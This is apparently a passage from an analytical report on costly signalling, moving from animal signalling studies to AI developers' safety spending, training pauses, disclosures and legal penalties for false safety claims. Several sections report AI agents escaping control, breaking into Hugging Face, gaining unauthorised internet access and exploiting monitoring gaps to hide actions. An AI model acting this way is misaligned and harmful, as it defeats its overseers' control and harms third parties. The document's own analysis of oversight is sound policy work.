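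The 2001 proof doesn't depend on sparrows, but the prediction that Lachmann and colleagues drew from it, that signals will cost little to produce when receivers can check them, has lost support. They called the sparrow example contentious at the time, and it now works better as a thought experiment than as evidence. The cichlid's stripe is a better illustration because it costs little to change, rivals can test it within seconds, and it tracks the outcome of fights. However, a single mirror experiment is weak evidence for a general prediction.

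Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues note that an earlier meta-analysis across many bird species found a positive link between plumage and status. But it included no unpublished data, and unpublished data changed the conclusion for house sparrows.

### From attacks to offspring

The experiments on sparrows, wasps and fish counted fights, wins and attacks rather than surviving offspring, so even a clear rise in attacks doesn't establish that cheating has no net benefit.

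In an invented example, an honest fish faces 10 attacks in a season. A bluffer scares off half its rivals, but the rest attack it 2.6 times as often, so it faces 13. If it loses only a few scales in those attacks and the frightened rivals leave it a good territory, it does better than the honest fish. With the same 2.6-fold increase, it probably does worse if one attack in ten causes a serious wound.

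The white-crowned sparrow experiment provides the other half of the calculation, a direct measure of what a bird can gain by cheating. False adults won 35% of their encounters with young birds, compared with 8% for the controls. Expressing that gain in offspring would require knowing how much those wins improve a bird's chance of surviving the winter.

Hormones may link fights to reproduction in wasps. Later research by Tibbetts's group examined how false faces affect juvenile hormone, and the researchers suggested that a drop in this hormone when a queen founds her nest could have long-term costs. Following painted queens until their colonies produce young would test this more directly, and would also show whether punishing a cheat is costly for its opponents.

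The alteration experiments also tested only large lies. The fish received two extreme stripes, and the sparrows were changed from the plumage of one class of bird to that of another. Such experiments can show whether a penalty exists, but not how quickly it rises when a signal is only slightly dishonest.

### Begging calls and peacocks' trains

Many researchers have instead measured what ordinary signals cost, often studying the begging of chicks and the peacock's train, which both look costly. Penn and Számadó cite studies that contradict the assumption that such signals are very costly to produce, including work by McCarty and by Moreno-Rueda on begging, and by Askew and by Thavarajah and colleagues on the train. More recently, Számadó and colleagues listed the train and begging calls among the handicap principle's flagship examples that have failed to support it.

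Low costs count against Zahavi's claim that signals have to be wasteful to be reliable. If a peacock can carry his train at almost no cost, its weight can't be the burden that proves his quality.

A low measured cost of the train in ordinary peacocks doesn't show that the train is honest, or that a high cost of cheating keeps it honest. The train might be honest because a male in poor condition would suffer badly if he grew one, or it might be a poor guide to quality, with nothing to keep it honest. A low cost in ordinary males is consistent with both. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what happens to a male in poor condition with a train fit for a better one.

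A low cost for the peacock's train would fit Lachmann and colleagues' proof but go against their prediction that the tail would be costly. Anyone who cites low-cost trains in support of the 2001 paper should also mention that prediction.

The energy a peacock uses to move around is only one possible cost of his train, so measuring it doesn't establish the total cost. Growing the feathers also takes resources, and predators may find him more easily. Energy use also doesn't directly measure how many offspring he loses. Penn and Számadó note that even the survival costs of sexual signals are less well documented than biologists generally assume.

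Finding that chicks use little energy to beg doesn't refute Godfray's model, because the cost in the model could come from predators that hear the calls. It also doesn't support models with a low equilibrium cost, in which begging is dangerous mainly for chicks that don't need the food. To test those models, researchers would have to make well-fed chicks beg like hungry ones and compare the cost to each.

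*Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* partly addresses the cost of cheating, because it concerns extra begging rather than the usual amount. Its title gives the main finding. If chicks can beg harder without harming their health, poor health isn't what stops them from exaggerating. The risk from predators or the harm to their siblings might still stop them. It is also possible that nothing does, and that begging is less honest than is assumed in the models.

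High costs wouldn't show that a signal is honest either. Some birds pretend to have a broken wing to draw a predator away from their nest. Számadó and colleagues point out that this display is deceptive even though it can be quite costly, since it brings the predator towards the parent. The parent performs it because saving the brood is worth the risk.

They also reinterpret Malte Andersson's classic experiment, in which he changed the tail lengths of male widowbirds, as showing that a large, conspicuous tail is a beneficial investment rather than a wasteful handicap. This is a fair criticism of Zahavi, but success with females measures only the benefit of an artificially lengthened tail, not the cost to a male of growing it and carrying it for a whole season. If that cost were small, it would be unclear why males didn't already have longer tails.

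Some researchers have studied the cost of cheating without altering animals' signals, by observing animals that are unlikely to live much longer. An animal close to death has less to lose by signalling too strongly, so its cost of cheating is lower. If this cost is what normally restrains signallers, animals with poor prospects should signal more strongly than their condition warrants. Biologists call this the terminal investment hypothesis, and Számadó and colleagues report that many studies support it, though not all.

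## What spending on AI safety shows about a developer

An AI developer's spending on safety can act as a signal to regulators, customers, investors and job applicants. The hidden quality is trustworthiness, meaning whether the developer would hold back a dangerous system even if that hurt its business. Spending is evidence of trustworthiness only if an untrustworthy developer wouldn't find it worthwhile to spend the same amount. Like the measured cost of a peacock's train, the developer's safety budget doesn't show what the same signal would cost a cheat.

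A signal can distinguish two kinds of signaller if they get the same benefit from it but bear different costs, or bear the same cost but get different benefits (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025, *Undermining Mental Proof*). A trustworthy developer may bear a lower net cost for safety spending because it values the safer systems that the money buys. It may also benefit more from trust because it expects to be trusted for longer. If a safety programme costs $4 billion and trust is worth $1 billion a year, the programme is worth the cost to a developer that expects ten years of trust, but not to one that expects its shortcuts to be discovered after two.

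### Two firms with the same budget

Suppose two firms, Careful and Careless, are each considering a $4 billion safety programme, which would earn either firm trust worth $3 billion. Careful also values safer systems for their own sake, at 50 cents for every dollar it spends, so its net cost is $2 billion. Careless doesn't value them for their own sake, so its net cost is the full $4 billion. Careful would gain $1 billion and Careless would lose $1 billion, so only Careful funds the programme, and outsiders can tell the firms apart.

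The table changes one assumption at a time. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Assumption | Careful's net cost | Careless's net cost | Value of trust to Careless | Does Careless match the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 4 | 3 | No, it would lose 1 |
| The safety work also brings each firm 1.5 in sales | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | Yes, it gains 0.5 |
| Careless relabels 2 of its existing work as safety | 2 | 2 | 3 | Yes, it gains 1 |
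| Careless is larger, so trust is worth twice as much to it | 2 | 4 | 6 | Yes, it gains 2 |

Careful reports a $4 billion budget in every row. Careless reports the same budget in the last three rows, so outsiders can't tell the two apart by the total in those rows.

The extra sales in the second row are realistic because much safety work also improves the product. In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, "alignment" covers how well a model both follows its user's instructions and adheres to human values. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions, whatever its developer thinks about catastrophic risk.

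A higher budget can sometimes separate the firms again. If costs and benefits grow in proportion to spending, $4.8 billion is enough in the second row, and Careful's net cost is $0.6 billion. In the third row, Careful has to spend $5 billion if Careless can relabel no more than $2 billion. In the last row, it has to spend $6 billion, which uses up everything it gains from trust. If Careless were any larger, no budget would be both worthwhile for Careful and too expensive for Careless, so a rich firm's large safety budget may show only that the firm is rich.

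### Early attempts to apply signalling theory

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied signalling theory to AI policy. They used the same four kinds of cost as Quek and gave examples of each:

- Tying hands includes public commitments to test and evaluate AI models.
- Sunk costs include large investments in testing facilities.
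- Instalment costs include continuing verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs include investments in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect.

The report defines a costly signal as one whose sender will lose something by backing down or breaking a promise. That loss is a cost of cheating, so the definition doesn't cover sunk costs, which make up most of a safety budget.

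The interpretability example has a different weakness. Only signallers who follow through are supposed to recover a reducible cost. But a developer can recover its investment in interpretability by selling a better product, even if it would never hold back a dangerous one, so the cost is reducible for trustworthy and untrustworthy developers alike.

One of the report's case studies concerns large language models. Its examples include Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its chatbot, Claude, and OpenAI's decision to publish GPT-4 with a "system card" describing the model's risks. Imbrie and colleagues also warned that companies may think about costs differently from governments, so an official may regard as a sacrifice what a company considers a normal business expense.

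*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) puts more emphasis on cheating. It considers a signal's "fakeability", or how hard it is to send the signal successfully without doing what it is supposed to show. It also discusses how perverse incentives change a signal's meaning. For example, if investors began ranking developers by the share of spending they devote to safety, every developer would have a reason to widen its definition of safety.

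### What developers disclose

Anthropic has made the most detailed disclosure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly publish how they allocate their computing power, or compute. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that safety took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in one sample week in July 2026, and 12% of the compute used for research carried out by AI itself.

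Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, which lowers its safety figure. A rival that counted such work as safety work could report a much higher share for the same research. If 6% of a company's research compute went to safety alone and another 10% served both purposes equally, the company could report either 6% or 16% without lying.

Compute figures also leave out much of what a company spends on safety. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. This may be why Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, could write in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. That phrase and the 6% figure can both be accurate, but only the figure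 is precise enough to check.

*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's estimate for its new monitoring. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses*, a HeadTopics news summary and so a weaker source, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, spoke in September of moving 5–10% of the company's compute from training new models to safety work.

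| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6% | Safety's share of compute for AI research, in one week |
| Anthropic | 12% | Safety's share of compute for research carried out by AI, in the same week |
| OpenAI | 5–10% | Compute moved from training new models to safety work |
| OpenAI | About 20% | Extra compute that safety monitoring requires |

Nobody can use these percentages to rank the two companies, because they are shares of different totals and because a company that moves 5% of its compute to safety may have been devoting a lot or a little to it before.

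In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job and publish how much of their compute goes to capability research. They argue that a basic version couldn't reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong incentives to exploit loopholes. They think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%, but an error of that size would still matter a lot for a category as small as Anthropic's safety research.

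### Promises to spend

Promising to spend money on safety costs less than spending it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible for this work in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share.

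The pledge had little value as a signal even before OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI got the good publicity immediately, while the cost would come later, and outsiders could not see how much compute the team received. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it referred to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If a company's compute doubled every year, 20% of its 2023 stock would be only 1.25% of its 2027 stock.

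Other pledges didn't specify an amount. In voluntary commitments to the White House, AI companies promised "generally" to advance AI safety research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on whether they kept such promises. A company meets the criterion for this one if it produces safety research or develops research tools for safeguards and evaluations. That is a reasonable reading of a vague promise, but a company with a very small safety team could satisfy it.

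A developer can also withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a commitment to pause if its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. A used car's fuel economy is already fixed when the dealer describes it, but a company's trustworthiness can change with its managers, owners and competitors. A developer's past spending on safety is therefore limited evidence of how it will behave in the future.

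### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Pausing training is harder to fake than spending on safety, because a developer can't train a model and postpone training it at the same time. OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026, the month after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause at the time.

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company resumed on 1 October, so this pause lasted a month at most.

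Anthropic's delay was still under way at the end of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Nolan adds that Anthropic might extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

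Anthropic also stopped the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This probably costs more per week than postponing training, because a finished model could be earning money.

These pauses were costly, but outsiders can't calculate the cost from the number of weeks. Mathur reports Amodei's argument that six weeks is a substantial delay when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay would cost Anthropic less if its rivals slowed down too, if the next model wasn't ready for training anyway, or if the spare compute went to paying customers.

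The strength of a pause as a signal also depends on what an untrustworthy developer would have done. OpenAI paused after serious incidents, but even a developer that cared only about profit might stop to fix a system whose agents were breaking into other companies, to avoid lawsuits and lost contracts. OpenAI's pauses are therefore weak evidence that it is trustworthy, although carrying on would have been strong evidence that it isn't.

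Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, which makes the delay more informative. But Anthropic had a lot to gain from looking careful. It had gone public only 11 days earlier, and Nolan describes protests outside its headquarters and the Center for AI Safety organising a public statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Scripps News put the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, so the rise was worth roughly $90 billion to shareholders. The delay may not have caused the rise, since investors had also heard rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

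Even if the delay did cause the rise, that wouldn't show that the signal was empty. Trustworthy signallers also have to gain from signalling, as Careful does in the original example. Whether the signal was empty depends on whether investors would have rewarded an untrustworthy company for the same delay, and we can't tell that from Anthropic's share price.

### When a sacrifice is informative

Defenders of costly signals can reply that some sacrifices make sense only for a developer committed to safety. For example, a company might hold back a finished, profitable model while its rivals kept selling theirs, even though no law or accident forced it to. An untrustworthy company would do this only if it expected to earn more from the resulting trust than it lost in sales.

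Here the trustworthy developer has to bear a real cost. The 2001 proof doesn't guarantee that a developer can signal honestly at almost no cost. States that want to reassure a rival have a similar problem. Disarming weakens a peaceful state too, though a state that was planning to attack gives up more.

Repeated sacrifices are better evidence than a single one. Suppose a company that doesn't value safety can gain $3 billion from a reputation for caution, and each pause costs it $1 billion. One pause is a good investment, but four cost more than the reputation is worth. A company that values caution for its own sake may still find the fourth worthwhile.

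Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead "at many points". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) finds the record mixed. He says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced by circumstances, in ways that aren't obvious. A forced sacrifice reveals little about the company's motives, so forced cases need to be separated from voluntary ones before anyone judges the overall record.

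Anthropic has also kept its recent measures easy to reverse. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents them as experiments rather than permanent commitments. One is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to help build the next. He wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. A short trial can still help show how such a rule would work, but Anthropic gives up less by trying it than by binding itself to the longer wait.

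### Spending that helps whatever the motive

Safety spending can also reduce risk without revealing anything about the developer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed. The regulator's calculation doesn't depend on the lab's motives.

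In Gan's baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures come from a calibrated model in which safety research produces knowledge that reduces danger, so they don't show that real safety research works this well. But they explain why a regulator might want more of it even from a developer whose intentions are unknown.

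From this point of view, imitation can be good. In the second row of the earlier table, Careless spends $4 billion on safety because the work also helps sales. Outsiders can no longer tell the firms apart, but both are now doing safety work. The signal also fails in the third row, but there Careless does only $2 billion of new work and relabels the rest, so the public gets half as much additional safety work from it.

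Amodei's strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a "Race to the Top", relies on other companies copying its responsible practices. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of these practices had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, each practice becomes less useful for identifying trustworthy developers as it spreads. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's position at the front also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

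*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces safety efforts.

Spending also has to produce safeguards that work, and a compute bill for monitoring doesn't show whether it has. The Straits Times reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

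### When AI makes effort cheap

Some signals of commitment rely on effort rather than money. A detailed safety report used to be evidence that skilled people had spent weeks thinking about a system's risks. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that AI weakens such signals because it can easily imitate the products of mental effort.

One of their examples is a thoughtful apology, which shows that the writer understands the harm and cares enough to think it through. They cite experiments by Glikson and Asscher in which people rated apologies written with heavy use of AI as less sincere and were less likely to forgive. Using AI only to correct spelling or grammar did not have these effects.

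How much information is lost depends on how AI changes each signaller's costs. Suppose a convincing safety report costs a careful developer 2 and a careless one 10, because the careless one has to start from nothing, and a good report earns trust worth 5. Only the careful developer writes one. If AI cuts the careless developer's cost to 2, both write reports, and readers can't use them to tell which developer is careful. If AI instead halves both costs, to 1 and 5, the careless developer would break even by writing one. Reports can then distinguish the two developers only if the trust they earn is worth no more than 5, whereas the limit was previously 10.

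Counts of completed safety work may become less informative in the same way. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says AI-driven searches are finding issues on a similar scale across the industry. The fixes may well have made Anthropic safer, but the number is poor evidence of unusual dedication if any developer with a capable model could match it.

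Wojtowicz and DeDeo also describe how a person can demonstrate knowledge without relying on visible effort, by answering probing questions that would be very hard to answer without that knowledge. AI weakens this test too if it can supply the answers. A safety team would find it harder to fake an in-person explanation of its decisions than a written report, but the explanation would still show only that the team understands the risks, not that its employer will act on them.

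AI makes reports and bug fixes easier to produce, but it may make a voluntary delay a costlier signal, for trustworthy and untrustworthy developers alike. According to HeadTopics, Amodei has acknowledged that using new models internally can shorten development and make further improvements come faster and faster. The faster a developer progresses with AI's help, the more progress it gives up by waiting six weeks.

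## Penalties for false safety claims by AI developers

A developer can also try to earn trust by describing its safety measures, which costs almost nothing. Like the car dealer's spoken claim about fuel economy, a statement that dangerous models run only in a sealed test environment is believable if the speaker would lose more by lying than they would gain. California, New York and the European Union now have fines for some false statements about AI safety. The California and New York fines are too small to deter a large developer by themselves, but the EU fine could deter one under some conditions.

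### What the three laws prohibit

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and tell the truth about whether they are following it. Only these larger developers can be fined under the law, so a smaller developer that lies breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

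SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for children therefore falls outside the law, though ordinary consumer law may cover it.

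Under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the state's attorney general can sue large developers that make false statements or fail to make required reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

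The EU's AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, whatever its revenue, and *Article 101* sets out the fines. The article's clause on misleading information covers what a provider tells the European Commission, so a false statement to customers or the press could bring a fine only if it also broke another part of the Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Article 101 of the EU AI Act |
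|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it can fine | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
| Relevant statements | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the developer's own framework | False statements by large developers | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to the Commission |
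| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

Both American maximums were once higher. According to an analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature, changes to the bill cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million. An amendment to New York's RAISE Act reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Lawyers writing in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest".

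The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no fine. Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own safety plan but risks a fine if it doesn't follow the plan. It can still change an inconvenient plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Signing a voluntary accord may also create some legal risk, because a court might treat a false claim of compliance as a deceptive business practice.

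### Whether the fine exceeds the gain

Nobody knows what a real developer would gain from a false safety claim or how likely punishment would be, so the following comparison of the gain with the expected penalty relies on invented figures:

- The developer has annual revenue of $40 billion.
- A false safety claim lets it release a model early, which brings in an extra $100 million in profit, or 0.25% of its annual revenue.
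- There is a 20% chance that an authority discovers the lie, proves a single violation and imposes the maximum fine.
- The developer keeps the $100 million even if caught, loses nothing else, and cares only about the average outcome.
- Every law applies to the claim.

| Fine | Maximum | Time the developer takes to earn it in revenue | Expected penalty | Chance of punishment needed to deter the lie |
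|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation of the RAISE Act | $1 million | 13 minutes | $0.2 million | Even certain punishment is too little |
| Later violation of the RAISE Act | $3 million | 39 minutes | $0.6 million | Even certain punishment is too little |
| Article 101 | $1.2 billion | 11 days | $240 million | 8.3% |

If California were certain to catch the lie, the developer would still come out $99 million ahead. At a 20% chance of punishment, the state would have to prove 500 violations to make the expected penalty equal the gain. One false claim might involve more than one violation. For example, a developer that skips a test its framework requires and then says it ran the test could be fined once for breaking the framework and again for the statement, but the two fines would total only $2 million.

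A fixed maximum fine also deters less as a company grows. If the gain from lying stays at 0.25% of revenue, a $1 million fine that is certain to be imposed deters only companies with revenue of $400 million or less. SB 53's fines apply only to larger companies, so on these assumptions a single fine can't deter any company subject to it.

When a company's turnover exceeds €500 million, 3% of it is more than €15 million, so the maximum European fine grows with the company. The chance of punishment needed to deter the lie stays at 8.3%, however large the company becomes. But the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of an infringement and keep the fine proportionate. If it imposed a tenth of the maximum, or $120 million, the necessary chance of punishment would rise to 83%. It would also be 83% if the Commission imposed the maximum but the developer gained $1 billion from the lie.

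### Enforcement up to November 2026

By late November 2026, there was no public report of a penalty under SB 53, or of any regulator or court penalising a frontier developer for a false claim about catastrophic risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent complaint under SB 53 in February. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI had placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage for such models, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

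OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't do. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state says OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's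 spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

No court has ruled on these allegations. The complaint's caption cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules.

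Other cases concern everyday harm to users. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging they had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The state asked for a temporary injunction in September. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists both the lawsuit and the injunction request as undecided. The Associated Press counted at least eight states with lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on children and adults.

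In 2024, two smaller companies, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the US Securities and Exchange Commission a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. The claims exaggerated the firms' technology rather than its safety, but the cases show that regulators can penalise false statements about AI under existing law.

Punishing a developer may cost a state tax revenue. AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, but a state that depends on a company's taxes has a reason to be lenient.

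### Losses beyond fines

In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of exposure, a lie worth $100 million doesn't pay if exposure costs the developer at least $500 million. A penalty under SB 53 can make up $1 million of that. The rest would have to come from other lawsuits and the reactions of customers, investors and staff.

California's lawsuit shows how general consumer law might contribute. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. In the example, giving up the profits would cost the developer $100 million. If two defendants each paid $2,500 per violation, the state would have to prove 80,000 violations to collect the other $400 million. That would be impossible if courts counted each misleading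 web page as one violation, but quite possible if they counted each customer who relied on it. Florida's law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, so the total penalty there also depends on how courts count violations.

Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue. People harmed by an AI system may be able to sue under other laws, which could add to a developer's penalties, but a false claim that hasn't yet led to harm is unlikely to prompt such a lawsuit.

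Investors are in a stronger position if a company's shares trade publicly. US securities law lets them sue over materially false statements that cause them losses. For a company worth $1.3 trillion, as Anthropic was in November, a 1% fall in the share price is a loss of $13 billion, more than ten times the maximum European fine in the example. The company wouldn't pay that amount, and its shareholders would bear most of the loss. A manager who owned few shares and expected a bonus for an early release might still gain by lying.

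Lost customers would hurt the developer more directly. If exposure cut its revenue by 2% for a year, and half of that revenue would have been profit, the developer would lose $400 million in profit. If 50 senior researchers also left, replacing them at an assumed $2 million each would cost another $100 million. Together these losses would deter the lie without any fine.

Only losses caused by the falsehood count towards the cost of cheating, though. A customer who leaves because a developer's agents attacked another company would probably have left even if the developer had made no claims about its safeguards. Customers also need a better alternative to switch to. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web, so customers worried about OpenAI had less reason to think a rival was safer.

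### What makes detection more likely

Few outsiders can check what happens inside a developer's test environment. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If false assurances are discovered only after an accident, a developer that expects to avoid accidents has little reason to fear a penalty for making them.

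Incident reports could reveal problems earlier, but SB 53 requires few of them. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report when a model deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 required it to report these incidents only if someone was hurt or the deception rule applied.

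An authority can also demand information. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states demanding more openness from the company. A liar benefits from withholding evidence if the penalty for withholding is smaller than the penalty for lying. Article 101 removes that advantage by setting the same maximum penalty for misleading the Commission, ignoring its requests for information and refusing it access to a model.

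Employees often know the most about a developer's risks, and SB 53 prohibits developers from silencing or punishing staff who manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general or federal authorities. Once an employee shows that reporting contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Legislators removed contractors from these protections before the bill passed. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections and doesn't require outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

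The number of people who feel safe to speak can greatly affect the chance that a false claim is exposed. Suppose that 20 people know a claim is false, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 33%. If 15 of them are contractors who stay silent because the law doesn't protect them, that chance falls to 10%.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can find false claims that no employee reports and mistakes that no employee has noticed. METR and Redwood Research found the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring during such a review, before those gaps had caused a publicly known accident. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators but doesn't guarantee evaluators any particular access. If a developer can choose its evaluators, withhold records from them or end their access after a bad report, their approval is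 weak evidence that its safety claims are true.

Audits depend less on the developer's goodwill when the law requires them, as Illinois law will from 2028. They can also protect honest developers by disproving false accusations. Audits and evaluators wouldn't make a $1 million fine deter a lie that gains the developer $100 million, because the fine is too small even if punishment is certain. But they could make other losses a stronger deterrent. Raising the chance of exposure from 20% to 50% reduces the loss needed to deter the lie from $500 million to $200 million.

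### Vague claims and silence

A developer can avoid penalties for false statements by saying nothing that anyone could prove false. "We take safety seriously" is harder to prove false than "we test every model for 30 days before using it internally". SB 53 makes complete silence difficult, since large developers must publish a framework and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments and the results. But they write the framework themselves, and vague promises are harder to break. This problem was central to the Midas Project's complaint, because OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what the framework had promised.

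Some promises are hard to check even when their wording is clear. OpenAI made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured, according to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026). The campaign group considers the most important one to be a requirement that directors consider only the company's mission in decisions about safety and security. A director who voted with profit in mind could easily give a different reason.

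Receivers can discourage silence by treating it as bad news. Suppose four developers have safeguards of quality 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the penalty for publishing a false figure is large enough to deter it. If all four stay silent, receivers assume the average, 2.5. The developers with safeguards of quality 3 and 4 therefore gain by publishing their figures. Receivers then assume that the remaining two average 1.5, so the developer with quality 2 publishes as well, and receivers can infer that the last developer's safeguards are of quality 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

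Receivers can infer less from a developer's silence when honest developers also have reasons to keep quiet. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and a developer with excellent safeguards may need them. Receivers then can't tell whether a redaction hides a weakness or a legitimate secret. The developer must describe the reason for each redaction where possible and keep the unredacted original for five years, so investigators can at least check it later.

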